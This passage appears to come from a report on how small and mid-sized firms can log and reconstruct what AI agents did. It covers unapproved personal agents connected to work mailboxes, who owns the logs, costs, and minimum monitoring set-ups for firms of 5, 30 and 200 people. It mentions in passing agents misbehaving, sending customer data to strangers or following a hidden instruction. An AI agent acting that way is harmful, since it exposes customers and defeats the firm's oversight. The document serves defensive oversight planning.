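A salesperson who finds the approved software slow may pay for an agent personally and connect it to the work mailbox. The vendor's contract is then with the salesperson, so the firm cannot open the agent's history, set how long the vendor keeps it or order the vendor to preserve it. If the salesperson leaves, they take the account and its history with them. The mail server may still record that an outside application connected, but not what task it was carrying out.

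An agent on a personal laptop is harder to trace because the firm may have no right to search the machine. In DSIT's survey, 66% of businesses allowed access only from devices the organisation owned. The rest allowed personal devices or did not know of such a rule. The rule does not stop an agent that connects to the firm's mailbox directly from its vendor's servers.

Banning agents may not help. Help Net Security points out that staff who want an unapproved tool can switch to a personal device, and that only a quarter of organisations in the Veeam survey gave all employees approved tools. A ban could even leave the firm aware of fewer agents, if people hid ones they would otherwise have mentioned. Approving and paying for one product with a usable log gives staff a reason to move their work where the firm can see it.

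In the Nationwide survey, 36% of firms had a written AI policy, but only 27% had rules on what data staff could enter. Data rules for agents should also name the accounts an agent may connect to, because an agent can read a whole mailbox without staff entering any data.

### Nobody whose job is to read the log

Without a SIEM to collect them, logs stay in the products that generated them, and each product has its own search page, time zone and deletion schedule. An investigator at a small firm may have to log in to four products before starting to search.

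A small organisation that buys a SIEM may still be unable to reconstruct what an agent did. Redelinghuys argues that agents do not produce the kind of session records that a SIEM is set up to interpret. Someone would have to configure the software to recognise which events matter and then respond to its alerts. For one agent, a folder of exported files and a spreadsheet will usually do the same job if someone checks them.

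Small organisations usually have nobody whose job is to reconstruct what an agent did. When DSIT asked to speak to the person most responsible for security in firms with 10 to 49 employees, the most common job title was office manager, at 26%, as in the wholesaler's story. Very few had a specialist IT role. In firms with 50 to 249 employees, 13% of those who answered were IT directors and another 14% were IT managers, technicians or administrators. These figures describe who answered the survey, not how many firms employ specialists.

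Ownership can be unclear even where specialists exist. Organisations in the Veeam survey gave responsibility for agents to innovation, engineering, data or security teams, and some split it between several. People were more confident of spotting a misbehaving agent when the security chief was in charge. However, confidence doesn't show that they could spot one, and well-run firms may simply be more likely to have a clear owner. Still, only an owner with an hour set aside each week can fix the other problems that prevent an organisation from reconstructing what an agent did.

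### Why a small firm may find it easier

Small organisations also have advantages, starting with fewer systems to check. An investigator who has to compare every pair of logs makes 6 comparisons with four systems and 780 with forty. The wholesaler has one agent, one shared mailbox and a handful of applications. Its office manager knows most of the customers, can ask every colleague about an email within ten minutes, and can often work out that the agent was responsible by ruling out everyone else.

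A failed link also matters less when there is another source of evidence. If the agent log and the application logs could each explain an incident in 33% of firms, independently of each other, at least one of them would work in 55%. The two are unlikely to be fully independent, but the chain underestimates how many firms can reconstruct an incident if it treats the agent log as the only source.

Many uses carry little risk. One small firm in DSIT's interviews had only a restricted chatbot on its website, which the interviewee compared to talking to the website itself. A copy of the conversations is probably enough of a record for that. If an agent drafts letters for a person to check and send, the sent folder is probably enough, because it holds the final text and the sender took responsibility for it.

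Logging can also cost more than the incidents it would explain. Among businesses that identified a security breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. For firms with fewer than 50 employees, only the worst 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. A hypothetical logging upgrade costing $12,900 a year would be hard to justify against those losses.

I find this argument convincing for agents that draft, schedule and answer general questions, but not for an agent that can read every customer's record. The cost figures cover only breaches that firms noticed, and DSIT suggests that small firms may report fewer breaches because they monitor less. Even in the smallest firm, asking colleagues cannot replace a log of what the agent read.

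### A minimum for 5, 30 and 200 people

A firm's needs depend more on what its agents can do than on its headcount, but its size limits who can do the work. The estimates here assume staff time costs $40 an hour and outside help $120. All the hours and prices are my planning assumptions, so a firm should replace them with its own quotes.

| | 5 people | 30 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One that drafts replies and books appointments | One that sends email and issues refunds | 15 in several departments |
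| Staff time to set up | 4 hours | 10 hours | 80 hours |
| Staff time each month | 1 hour | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Rehearsals each year | 2 hours | 16 hours | 80 hours |
| Outside help to set up | None | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| Outside help each month | None | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Extra accounts and log storage | $15 a month | $45 a month | $1,000 a month |
| First-year cost | $900 | $9,500 | $52,000 |
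| Cost in later years | $740 | $5,500 | $36,800 |

In the five-person firm, the owner lists the agent, gives it a separate account and switches on whatever logs the mail service and calendar offer. A person sends every reply, and the agent has no access to payments. Once a month the owner reads ten runs, saves a copy of the agent's history and checks that no new application has connected to the mailbox. Twice a year the owner carries out ten known actions and spends an hour trying to find them in the records.

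This firm could tell which appointments the agent made and what its customers received, but often not which old emails the agent had read or why it chose a particular time. Once the product deletes its history, anything the owner did not save is gone. If an appointment is wrong, an apology and a new booking will usually be enough.

The wholesaler needs more because its agent can send a customer's data to a stranger. Its 30 hours of outside help cover separate storage and logging for the database and refund tools. Of the six monthly hours, two are for answering alerts, two for reading a random sample, one for comparing the agent log with the application logs, and one for checking that exports still arrive. Two hours of alerts a month is well under the ceiling of 15 minutes a day, so the firm would need to have few, strict alert rules.

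The firm could replace some of this logging by reducing the agent's permissions. If the office manager issued all ten daily refunds by hand, at three minutes each, it would take 125 hours a year and cost $5,000. That is nearly as much as the full set of minimum measures costs in later years, and it would do nothing about misdirected invoices. At two refunds a day, issuing them by hand would cost $1,000 a year, and the firm could drop the refund log, its alerts and its cap.

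With this set-up, the wholesaler could trace most emails and refunds and tell whether an error came from a wrong search or a wrong file. It would still need the vendor to tell it whether a hidden instruction or the model had changed. After 30 days it would lose the exact text the model had read. It would also have no records from an agent that a salesperson connected yesterday.

A firm of 200 people has too many agents for one office manager to know them all. It needs a named owner for each agent, a central log service and someone who spends about a day a week on the records but is not able to delete them. Whoever approves software purchases should refuse any agent that can change customer data but cannot export its tool calls. The firm can then rank its agents by the harm they could do and rehearse the five riskiest twice a year, at eight hours a time.

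The hardest incidents for this firm will cross departments. If a sales agent passes a request to a finance agent from another vendor, both logs may be complete but have no shared identifier to connect them. The central service can store both logs but cannot supply the missing identifier. The firm will also not run a rehearsal for the other ten agents, so it will have their logs without knowing whether anyone could use them.
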